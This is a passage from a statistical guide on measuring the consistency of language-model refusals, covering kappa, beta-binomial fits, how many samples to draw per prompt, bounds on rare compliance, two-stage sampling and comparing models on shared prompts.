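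Pooling different kinds of prompt causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt with probability 0.95 and every harmless one with probability 0.05. Kappa is 0 in each group. Combining equal numbers of both raises kappa to 0.81, because the prompts now differ greatly in refusal probability, while raw agreement stays at 90.5%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling tasks with different average scores can raise the intraclass correlation above its value on any single task. Splitting results by prompt type therefore matters even more for kappa than for raw agreement.

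Judge errors also lower kappa sharply when refusals are very common. A model that refuses the same 99% of prompts every time and always answers the rest has a kappa of 1. If the judge mislabels 1% of responses at random, raw agreement falls only to 98%, but kappa falls to 0.49.

Mellenbergh and van der Linden have a different objection to kappa, which is that it ignores any order among the categories. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to compare judges who sort cases into unordered categories, such as clinical diagnoses. Test decisions are ordered, as are refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but kappa counts a change from refusal to partial compliance the same as a change from refusal to full compliance. Weighted kappa allows different penalties, but Mellenbergh and van der Linden see no rational way to choose them when decisions are compared only with each other.

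They also point out that kappa can reach 1 only if both rounds of testing pass the same share of people. A low value may simply mean that conditions changed between the rounds. This matters if an evaluator compares a run in March with one in June, after the provider has updated the model. It matters less for samples collected together under fixed conditions, because they share one underlying refusal rate.

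Their most fundamental objection, that consistent decisions can still be wrong, applies to raw agreement too. If a procedure accepts every candidate, including the unsuitable ones, raw agreement is perfect and kappa is undefined because the decisions don't vary. The same happens with a model that refuses everything, and an evaluator should then report kappa as "undefined" instead of 0 or 1.

Despite these problems, kappa is worth reporting alongside raw agreement and the refusal rate for each group of prompts. Raw agreement shows how often two users would get the same decision, and kappa shows how consistently the less common decision falls on the same prompts. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs raw agreement, and someone trying to fix its failures also needs kappa. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend similar measures for agents: accuracy, the intraclass correlation and the variance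 within each question, which is half the pairwise disagreement. Their labels for the intraclass correlation, such as "poor" for anything below 0.50, don't suit refusals because a nearly perfect model can score below 0.50.

### Huynh's and Subkoviak's methods

Kappa summarizes the spread of refusal probabilities in one number, but an evaluator needs the whole distribution to predict how many prompts would flip in a larger sample. Testing specialists, who usually had data from only one sitting of a test, also needed a whole distribution.

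Huynh's 1976 method assumes that people's true levels follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Given a person's level, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. Together, these assumptions form the beta-binomial model. For refusals, prompts take the place of people, so the prompts' refusal probabilities follow the beta distribution and the number of refusals in N samples of a prompt is binomial.

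Subkoviak published a different approach the same year. According to Brennan and Wan, he estimated the consistency of each person's result separately and then averaged over people, without assuming a shape for the distribution of true levels. The two methods are more similar than this suggests, because one way Subkoviak recommended for estimating true levels is equivalent to assuming the beta-binomial model, as Mellenbergh and van der Linden note.

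Working person by person is difficult because nobody knows a person's true level. Lee explains that using observed scores instead biases the results, because they are more spread out than true scores. For Model B with five samples per prompt, this substitution would give a decision consistency of about 0.86 instead of 0.82. Evaluators who sample each prompt repeatedly can follow Subkoviak's approach and avoid this bias by counting pairs.

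The bias still affects a histogram of observed refusal shares, which will look too wide. Lee describes a correction by Brennan and Lee that moves each observed share towards the overall average:

adjusted share = √R × observed share + (1 − √R) × P

R is the reliability of the observed shares. For N samples, it equals N × kappa / [1 + (N − 1) × kappa]. With five samples and an overall refusal rate of 0.9, an observed share of 0.60 becomes 0.68 if kappa is 0.2 and 0.61 if kappa is 0.8.

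Kher and colleagues also combine beta and binomial distributions, but they do so to estimate a range of plausible refusal probabilities for each prompt. They start from a beta distribution for each prompt and update it with that prompt's responses, whereas Huynh's method fits one beta distribution to the whole set of prompts.

### A worked example

The two parameters follow directly from the refusal rate and kappa. A beta distribution has a mean of α/(α + β), and the kappa it implies is 1/(α + β + 1), so:

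α = P(1 − kappa)/kappa and β = (1 − P)(1 − kappa)/kappa

A model with a refusal rate of 0.9 and a kappa of 0.8 has a (1 − kappa)/kappa of 0.25, an α of 0.225 and a β of 0.025. Because both parameters are far below 1, the refusal probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. The model refuses about 81% of prompts more than 99% of the time and about 4% of prompts less than 1% of the time, leaving about 16% in between. Pairwise disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.8), or 3.6%.

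The expected flip rate is the chance that N samples of a prompt are neither all refusals nor all compliances. The first sample is a refusal with probability α/(α + β), which is 0.9. After j refusals in a row, the next sample is also a refusal with probability (α + j)/(α + β + j). This gives 0.98 for the second sample and 0.989 for the third, because each refusal makes it more likely that the prompt is one the model nearly always refuses. Multiplying these probabilities for five samples gives a 0.860 chance that all are refusals. Swapping α and β gives the chance that all five are compliances, 0.065. Subtracting both from 1 gives an expected flip rate of about 7.5%. For 20 samples, the two chances are 0.830 and 0.047, and the flip rate is about 12.3%.

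### Putting flip rates on one scale

Suppose one study reports a flip rate of 7.5% from 5 samples per prompt, another reports 12.3% from 20, and both models refused 90% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, both results correspond to a kappa of 0.8 and a pairwise disagreement of 3.6%, so the second flip rate is higher only because that study took more samples per prompt. An evaluator can convert a published flip rate in a spreadsheet, using only that rate, the refusal rate and N. They try different values of kappa until the formula reproduces the flip rate, then use that kappa to calculate the pairwise disagreement or the flip rate for any other N.

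Larsen's results, for example, cover 3,504 cases if each combination of a prompt and one of his four models is a separate case. If partial answers count as compliance, the overall refusal rate is 82.9%, and 17.8% of the cases flipped in 20 samples. A kappa of about 0.82 reproduces these figures, with a pairwise disagreement of 5.2%. With five samples from the same mix of temperatures, the same refusal rate and kappa would give a flip rate of 10.8%.

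These conversions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. The table compares three models that all have a refusal rate of 0.9, a kappa of 0.8 and a pairwise disagreement of 3.6%.

| Spread of refusal probabilities | Flip rate, 5 samples | Flip rate, 20 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.2% of prompts at 0.5, the rest at 0 or 1 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| Beta distribution | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| 91.8% of prompts at 0.98, the rest at 0 | 8.8% | 30.5% |

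The three flip rates differ little at 5 samples but more than fourfold at 20. Converting a 20-sample flip rate to a 5-sample one is therefore fairly safe, but a 20-sample rate predicted from a 5-sample one can be far off. Pairwise disagreement is the same in every row, which is another reason to publish it.

### Checking the fit

The beta-binomial model predicts how many prompts should have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N refusals, and an evaluator can compare these predictions with the actual counts. The chi-square statistic provides a formal test. It is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A value much larger than chance would produce means that the model fits badly. Neighbouring refusal counts with very few expected prompts should be grouped, because small expected counts make the test unreliable. Mellenbergh and van der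 Linden cite such a check on eight tests from a statistics course, where the fit was acceptable for six.

A bad fit often has a recognizable pattern. If far more prompts than expected have exactly one label that differs from the rest, judge errors are a likely cause. An unexpected cluster in the middle may mean that one topic differs from the others, as copyright did for Larsen, and the evaluator should fit that topic separately.

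As a rough check against Larsen's published figures, the beta distribution fitted above predicts that 6.7% of cases should have fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, and he found 5.3%. The distribution therefore predicts too many evenly split prompts and too few with only a handful of labels that differ from the majority. Judge errors could explain this, or pooling the temperatures could, because a prompt may be perfectly stable at low temperatures and vary only at the highest. The misfit is small enough for the 5-sample prediction to be useful, but a prediction for 100 samples would depend heavily on prompts whose labels rarely differ, which the distribution fits least well.

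## Deciding how many samples to draw per prompt

Suppose a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100. Three samples will almost always show that it usually refuses, but there is only a 3% chance that any of them will be a compliance. The right number of samples depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the model's usual decision, its refusal probability p, or how often it could comply without the samples showing it. The calculations here assume two labels, independent samples and, except where judge errors are discussed, an accurate judge.

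### Finding the majority label

Let q be the long-run share of responses that carry a prompt's more common label. An evaluator draws an odd number of samples, n, and takes whichever label comes up more often. This gives the right answer if more than half the samples carry the more common label, which has probability:

P(correct) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. For three samples, the formula reduces to q³ + 3q²(1 − q). If 90% of responses agree, this is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97%. If 60% agree, it is 65%, barely better than the 60% from a single sample.

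| Responses that agree in the long run | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 11 samples | 21 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of samples needed rises steeply as the split between refusals and compliant responses approaches even. To identify the majority behavior correctly at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 3 samples when 90% of responses agree, 15 when 70% do, nearly 70 when 60% do and about 270 when 55% do.

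The evaluator doesn't know q in advance, so a fixed n will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. *BARS* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding the majority answer. The user sets a maximum number of samples and a tolerable error rate, and the procedure can stop early after a long enough run of identical answers. If the answers are too evenly split to meet the error target within the budget, it returns no answer. The version used in the paper's language-model experiments is calibrated by experiment and has no theoretical guarantee. A result of "no clear majority" is still useful for refusals, because if the model refuses a prompt 52% of the time, the majority label barely helps predict the next response.

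### Estimating the refusal probability

The observed share of refusals in n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability that the model refuses the prompt. When p is 0.9, the standard error is 13 percentage points with 5 samples, 7 with 20 and 3 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small samples. For 4 refusals out of 5, it runs from 45% to 115%. For 5 out of 5, it has no width at all, because the estimated standard error is zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of p for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of p:

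[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96.

| Observed share of refusals | 5 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 23% to 88% | 39% to 78% | 50% to 69% |
| 80% | 38% to 96% | 58% to 92% | 71% to 87% |
| 100% | 57% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Five refusals out of five are therefore compatible with a model that answers the prompt 40% of the time. To estimate p to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 96 samples if p is 0.5 and about 35 if it is 0.9.

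A benchmark average is much more precise than the figure for any one prompt, because errors on different prompts partly cancel out. But measuring small differences can still take many samples. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, report that with 32 responses to each question of AIME 2024, a maths benchmark, one small Qwen model's average score still had a margin of 1.85 points either side.

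### Ruling out rare compliance

For a dangerous request, the evaluator may see nothing but refusals and want to know how much that proves. If the model complies with probability c, the chance of N refusals in a row is (1 − c)ᴺ. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the value of c at which that chance falls to 5%:

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 20 refusals in a row, the limit is 13.9%, and after 100 it is 3.0%. Setting (1 − c)ᴺ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − c) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small c, ln(1 − c) is close to −c, so c is about 3/N, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

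| Refusals in a row, with no compliance | Highest compliance rate still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Drug researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and the exact formula is better for smaller ones. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a formula that allows other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and 20 refusals in a row are consistent with a compliance rate of up to 21%.

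After twenty refusals, the evaluator can't rule out that the model complies 14% of the time, but this limit is not an estimate of how often it complies. Drug regulators ask for the rule of three when assigning frequencies to some side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is.

Finding no compliances is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some. If it mislabels one compliance in five as a refusal, the upper limit on the compliance rate after 100 apparent refusals rises from 3.0% to 3.7%.

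The 95% applies to each prompt separately. If a benchmark contains 100 prompts that the model answers 10% of the time, about 12 of them will show no compliance in 20 samples. Combining prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose a study draws 20 samples for each of 876 prompts, and the model refuses all 17,520 times. The average compliance rate would almost certainly be below 0.02%, but one prompt could still have a rate of 14%, because it would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the average.

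The evaluator needs more samples if users may retry a prompt after a refusal. Showing with 95% confidence that a user who tries ten times has at most a 5% chance of getting an answer means showing that c is below about 0.5%. That takes roughly 585 refusals in a row, or about 58 per attempt.

### Larsen's subsampling results

Larsen tried to find the right number of samples using the 20 responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each prompt, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. He repeatedly drew random subsets of each prompt's 20 responses and checked whether the subset's majority label matched the majority label of all 20. The last column of the table below is calculated from his figures.

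| Samples drawn | Agreement, all prompts | 95% confidence interval | Agreement, prompts that flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.5% | 91.0% to 93.8% | 77% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 93.8% to 96.2% | 85% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 95.1% to 97.3% | 88% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 96.7% to 98.5% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | | 100% |

He repeated the exercise at each temperature, using the majority of the five seeds as the reference. In the abstract, he argues against a single threshold and advises drawing more samples at higher temperatures to reach more than 97% agreement. In the discussion and conclusion, however, he recommends at least three samples per prompt for 95% agreement, without mentioning temperature, and says that decisions about deployment need ten or more.

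| Temperature | Agreement, 1 sample | Agreement, 3 samples | Advice that depends on temperature | Flat minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 5 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 5 | 3 |
| All four pooled | 92.5% | 95.1% | 10 | 3 |

The different targets explain part of the conflict. But by Larsen's own figures, the flat minimum is more samples than necessary at temperature 0 and gives just under 95% agreement at temperature 1.0.

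### Why the agreement figures are too high

Larsen compared his samples with the majority label of a set that included them. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time. The majority label of three samples will match that of five separate samples 50% of the time, but the match rate rises to 81% if the three are drawn from the five. Agreement reaches 100% when the evaluator draws every available sample, because the set is then compared with itself.

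This undermines the advice to take five samples at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Larsen had only five at each temperature, so using all five was bound to give 100%. His data can't show that five are enough, only that three fell short of 97% even though the overlap raised their result.

Average agreement for one sample is the mean SSI, so the one-sample figures add no new information and change with the judge. With Claude as the judge, Llama's mean SSI was 94.4%, which lowers the error rate of a single response from 7.5% to 5.6%, although the model's behaviour is the same.

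Prompts whose labels never change also raise the average agreement with the majority. With the Llama judge, 68% of prompts received the same label all 20 times, so any sample from them matches the majority. All the errors come from the 32% that flipped, where one response matched the majority only about 77% of the time. For comparison, an evaluator who drew no samples and guessed "refuse" for every prompt would have been right for between 76% and 91% of them. That range follows from the model's overall refusal rate of 83.1% and the 7.5% of labels outside the majority.

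Even the majority label from 20 samples can differ from the model's most likely label. If the model gives one label 60% of the time, 20 samples will fail to produce a majority for it about 24% of the time, and roughly half of these failures are ties. A fairer test would use separate responses for the sample and the reference, for example by drawing 40 per prompt and reserving 20 as the reference.

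Larsen's temperature-dependent advice is better than the flat minimum, because more prompts become unstable as the temperature rises. But temperature is a poor guide to how many samples any single prompt needs. With Claude's labels, a single response matched the majority for about 71% of the prompts that flipped at temperature 0 and 69% of those that flipped at 1.0. These figures are similar partly because a prompt that flips in five samples can't have an SSI above 0.8. One sample at temperature 0 is still unreliable for prompts where the decision varies, and the evaluator can't tell from one sample which prompts those are.

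### When Broadwater's estimates settled

Broadwater used far more samples in a method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. The method is based on electronics testing, where engineers expose devices to heat, vibration or high voltage to make faults appear sooner. Here the main stress is the model's sampling temperature. Broadwater sampled each of about 90 prompts 100 times at a temperature of 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

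Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rates settled after a modest number of samples, with diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that for most prompts the estimates settled only after 20 to 50 samples.

Mathematically, the standard error keeps falling without such a plateau. It drops by 37% between 20 and 50 samples and by another 29% between 50 and 100. For a prompt that fails 20% of the time, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 20 samples and 6 with 50. That may be enough for a rough estimate, so the range is a reasonable guide for prompts that fail fairly often.

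A settled running estimate is a poor guide to rare failures. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will contain no failure. The running estimate then stays at zero throughout and looks settled, even though by the exact formula the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. Broadwater suggests stopping once the estimates settle, but that rule would stop soonest on the prompts where a rare failure is easiest to miss.

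Averages over prompts can also look settled while the estimates for individual prompts are still poor. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* describes failure estimates as starting near zero with few samples and rising as more are drawn. With independent samples, the average estimate shouldn't rise, because the expected share of failures is the same for one sample as for 100. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise. In the other paper, Broadwater describes the average estimates as already above zero with one sample.

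Broadwater drew fewer samples at higher temperatures, expecting failures to be more common there. That makes sense for finding at least one failure but not for measuring how often failures occur. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* reports that estimates took longer to settle at higher temperatures. One of the four models, GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often as the temperature rose.

For small models, cost is a weak reason to stop at 50 samples per prompt. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts, including the judge, at about $0.95 per model with 50 samples each and $0.06 with three. At those prices, 300 samples per prompt would cost about $5.70, and if the model refuses every time, that is enough to rule out a compliance rate above 1%. But a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, according to Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026).

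### Sampling in two stages

Failures tend to concentrate in a few prompts. When Broadwater drew three samples at temperature 0, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure. An evaluator can therefore draw a few samples for every prompt, then more for the prompts that flip. The highest-stakes requests should get more samples whatever the early results show, because a first stage of five samples will miss most prompts that the model answers only 5% of the time.

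Neyman allocation gives the most precise average refusal rate for a fixed number of samples. It makes each prompt's number of samples proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single response. Suppose 90 prompts have p at 0.99, 10 have p at 0.5 and the budget is 1,000 samples. The rule gives about 7 samples to each stable prompt and 36 to each unstable one. Compared with drawing 10 samples for every prompt, this cuts the variance of the average by 43%.

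In practice, the evaluator has to estimate p from the first stage. Shen and colleagues tested a method that combines each prompt's early results with the pattern across the whole benchmark, so that it doesn't treat a short run of identical results as proof that p is 0 or 1. Across 107 model-benchmark combinations, which measured correct answers rather than refusals, the method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 samples per task and 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of p would have reduced it by about 60%.

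Kher and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on refusals, using GPT-4o mini and JailbreakBench. They wanted to count the prompts that the model refuses with a probability above some threshold. After each response, they chose the next prompt by how much another response to it was likely to reduce their uncertainty about the count. This method needed 54% to 84% fewer samples than sampling all prompts equally when the threshold was 0.8 or lower, but it had no significant advantage when the threshold was 0.95.

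The formula for a run of refusals helps explain the difference. It takes 59 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that p is above 0.95, but only 14 to show that it is above 0.8. At the higher threshold, even prompts the model nearly always refuses need many samples, so few samples can be saved.

### Correcting the average

Extra samples can bias the average refusal rate if the evaluator draws them only for prompts that flipped. For example, Model B from the opening section refuses every prompt with probability 0.9. Suppose the evaluator draws five samples per prompt, adds 15 more for each prompt that flips, and averages the refusal shares of all the prompts.

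About 59% of the prompts give five refusals by chance and keep a refusal share of 100%, because the plan draws no more samples for them. The other 41% get 15 more responses, which bring their average share up to 86.4%. The overall average is 94.4%, so the model appears to comply 5.6% of the time instead of 10%.

Pooling all the responses causes a different error. Suppose a model always refuses 90 prompts and refuses another 10 half the time, for a true average refusal rate of 95%. The unstable prompts will have about 19 responses each and the stable ones only 5, so refusals make up 85% of the pool.

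The simplest way to avoid the bias is to calculate the average from the first five samples of every prompt and use the rest only to describe individual prompts. Flip rates should also come from the first five, since they depend on the number of samples.

Shen and colleagues use both stages. They give every prompt at least one new sample in the second stage, even if its early results were all the same. They then calculate a separate average for each stage, with equal weight for every prompt, and combine the two:

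estimate = w × first-stage average + (1 − w) × second-stage average

The early results determine how many new samples a prompt gets but don't affect how those samples turn out, so the second-stage average is unbiased. The combined estimate is also unbiased if the evaluator fixes the weight w before seeing any results. The same method works for pairwise disagreement if every prompt gets at least two new samples, because a single sample can't form a pair.

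An alternative that takes less compute is to draw new samples for all the prompts that flipped and for a random selection of those that didn't. Each randomly selected prompt then represents several others in the average.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

An evaluator who sees results as they arrive can also bias the estimate by choosing when to stop. Suppose a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, and the evaluator samples until the first compliance, then reports 1 divided by the number of samples as the compliance rate. The reported rate will average 25.6%, because an early compliance produces a very high estimate (100% if it comes on the first sample).

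Confidence intervals have a similar weakness. Hsu and Shekhar, in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), point out that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the evaluator chose the number of samples beforehand. They instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops sampling.

Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values and update it after each response. Kher and colleagues and Pilditch both argue that the updated range is valid whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop sampling. That is true if the starting assumptions are right, but the intervals may still contain the true value less often than their stated probability. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited amount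 of data.

Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, presents optstop, a free program that stops sampling when an interval becomes narrower than a width the user has set. As a fallback, it can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned responses each, it would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the responses and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the nine tests measured refusals.

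The program optstop has a safeguard for rare events. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, so it collects more responses. The safeguard applies only near zero, so an evaluator looking for rare compliance should score compliance as 1 and refusal as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that refuses 99.5% of the time would have a success rate near 100%, and the safeguard would not apply.

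### A plan for 500 harmful prompts

A fixed plan in two stages can be simpler than a program that decides after each batch. For 500 harmful prompts at one temperature, it might look like this:

1. Before collecting any responses, choose the 20 most dangerous prompts and draw 300 samples of each, or 6,000 in total. A prompt with no compliance in 300 samples has a compliance rate below 1%, at 95% confidence.

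2. Draw five samples of each of the other 480 prompts, or 2,400 in total.

3. Draw 20 new samples of every prompt that flipped. If 80 did, this takes 1,600.

4. Draw 20 new samples of 40 prompts chosen at random from the 400 that didn't flip, which takes 800.

5. Stop, whatever the results.

The total is 10,800 samples, whereas drawing 300 for every prompt would take 150,000. Suppose the model refuses in 70% of the new responses for the group that flipped and 99% of those for the random selection. The average refusal rate for the 480 prompts is then (80 × 0.70 + 400 × 0.99) / 480, or 94.2%. The evaluator can use all 300 samples from each of the 20 most dangerous prompts without introducing bias, because that number was chosen in advance.

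The random selection also helps estimate how many flipping prompts the first stage missed. If 6 of the 40 prompts flip in their new samples, about 60 of the 400 that seemed stable would probably flip in 20 samples.

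## Comparing models and reporting the result

Different prompts or new samples would have given a different refusal rate and consistency score. A gap between two models therefore means little until the evaluator knows how much each score could vary by chance.

### Intervals that treat the prompt as the unit

Counting every response as separate evidence makes a score look far too precise. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 samples of each of 100 prompts, and 90% of the 2,000 responses are refusals. The formula for 2,000 independent responses gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But repeated samples of one prompt give almost no information about how the model handles the others. If kappa is 0.8, meaning that most of the variance is between prompts, the correct standard error is 2.7 points, four times as large.

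The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, avoids this mistake if it keeps each prompt's samples together:

1. From the M prompts in the study, draw M at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Bring along all the samples of each prompt drawn.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

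Larsen used this method for the mean SSI, which was 0.944 for Llama 3.1 8B, with an interval from 0.936 to 0.951. For flip rates he used the Wilson interval, which works because each prompt contributes a single yes or no. For any other average of prompt scores, such as pairwise disagreement, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the prompt scores divided by √M. Kappa combines two averages, so the bootstrap is the easiest choice.

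Resampling the responses within each prompt, as well as the prompts themselves, makes a model look more consistent than it is. The resampled set contains copies of the same response, which always agree. With five samples per prompt, this resampling lowers pairwise disagreement by a fifth on average.

Prompts can also be related to each other. If a benchmark contains ten paraphrases of each request, the evaluator should resample whole requests, keeping all their paraphrases and samples together. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, can calculate standard errors for such groups. Inspect's *CHANGELOG.md* (2025) dates this feature to February 2025.

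### The prompts tested, or all prompts like them

The interval of 2.7 points describes how the model would do on other prompts of the same kind. For these 100 prompts alone, the interval is much narrower because the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the responses, and the standard error falls to 0.3 points. The figure of 0.7 points is wrong for both purposes.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

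Claims about a model's safety are nearly always general, so the wider interval is usually the right one. It still covers only prompts similar to those tested, so an interval from AdvBench doesn't show how a model would handle jailbreaks or requests from its actual users.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for refusals is:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

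The left side is the log of the odds that the model refuses prompt i. The term μ is the model's general tendency to refuse, and uᵢ is how far prompt i departs from it. The method assumes that the uᵢ follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from all the prompts together. This separates variation between prompts from variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one task, results were more consistent for each question but differed more between questions.

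In the NIST tests, mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, with narrower intervals. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version in *HiBayES* (2025) for small studies, including those with fewer than 20 data points. The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions, and a single bell curve may fit refusals badly if one topic differs greatly from the rest, as copyright did in Larsen's study. Adding a term for each topic would help. An evaluator with several hundred prompts can get a sound interval from the bootstrap without assuming any particular curve.

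### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely than others to get an answer from any model. Testing both models on the same prompts removes much of this shared variation, as long as the evaluator analyses the difference on each prompt rather than the two averages separately.

Suppose two models each answer the same 200 harmful prompts once. Model C refuses 180 and Model D refuses 170, a gap of 5 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the gap and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 11.5. Now suppose the models differed on only 18 prompts, with C alone refusing 14 and D alone refusing 4. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt gives a variance of 18/200 − 0.05², or 0.0875, for the difference on a prompt. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.0875/200), or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to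 9.1, which excludes zero.

The same method works for consistency. The evaluator subtracts one model's pairwise disagreement from the other's on each prompt, averages the differences, and divides their standard deviation by √M to get the standard error. For kappa, the bootstrap should draw the same prompts for both models each time and recalculate the difference in kappa.

Larsen ran his four models on the same prompts but published a separate interval for each. Even without pairing the results by prompt, Gemma's flip rate is clearly lower than Llama's, by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. Llama's mean SSI (0.944) and Qwen 2.5's (0.938) are too close to distinguish this way. A paired comparison could distinguish them only if the two models' scores had a correlation above about 0.7 across prompts.

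For a fair paired comparison, both models need the same number of samples per prompt, because flip rates and the SSI change with N. They also need the same judge, label definitions, system prompt and token limit. Using the same seeds adds little, because the same random numbers will pick different tokens when the models' token probabilities differ.

A temperature of 1.0 may produce more variation in one model than in another, and products have different default temperatures. Someone choosing between two products should compare each at its own default. A researcher studying how training affects consistency would do better to compare the models at several matched temperatures.

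### More prompts or more samples

With a fixed number of calls to the model, the evaluator has to choose between testing more prompts and drawing more samples of each. For M prompts with n samples each, the variance of the average refusal rate is:

Var(p)/M + average of p(1 − p)/(Mn)

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the randomness of the responses. Drawing more samples reduces only the second.

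The table applies this to a budget of 200 calls, using the model from the earlier worked example. Its refusal rate is 0.9 and its kappa is 0.8, so the variance is 0.072 between prompts and 0.018 within them. The last column assumes the same beta distribution as that example, where the true pairwise disagreement is 3.6%.

| Plan | Standard error of refusal rate | Standard error of pairwise disagreement |
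| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 prompts, 1 sample each | 2.1 points | no estimate possible |
| 100 prompts, 2 samples each | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 40 prompts, 5 samples each | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 prompts, 20 samples each | 8.5 points | 3.5 points |

For a fixed number of calls, sampling each prompt once gives the most precise refusal rate but no information about consistency. To estimate average disagreement, it is better to sample many prompts two or three times each than a few prompts many times. Even then, 200 calls are barely enough to show that the disagreement is above zero. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to half a percentage point would take about 1,400 prompts with two samples each.

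Few benchmarks have 1,400 suitable prompts. Once every prompt is in use, more data can only come from repeated samples, which make the estimated refusal rate only slightly more precise. With 100 prompts, going from 2 samples each to 20 lowers the rate's standard error from 2.8 points to 2.7. The reason to take 20 samples is to learn more about individual prompts.

### Does repeated sampling add precision?

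Two recent papers seem to disagree about how much repeated sampling helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually creates more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeats helps a great deal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to repeats.

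Wang measures the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores. The same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The randomness in each model's answers doesn't cancel, and in one comparison of two versions of a coding model during training, it was about six times as large as the uncertainty from the questions.

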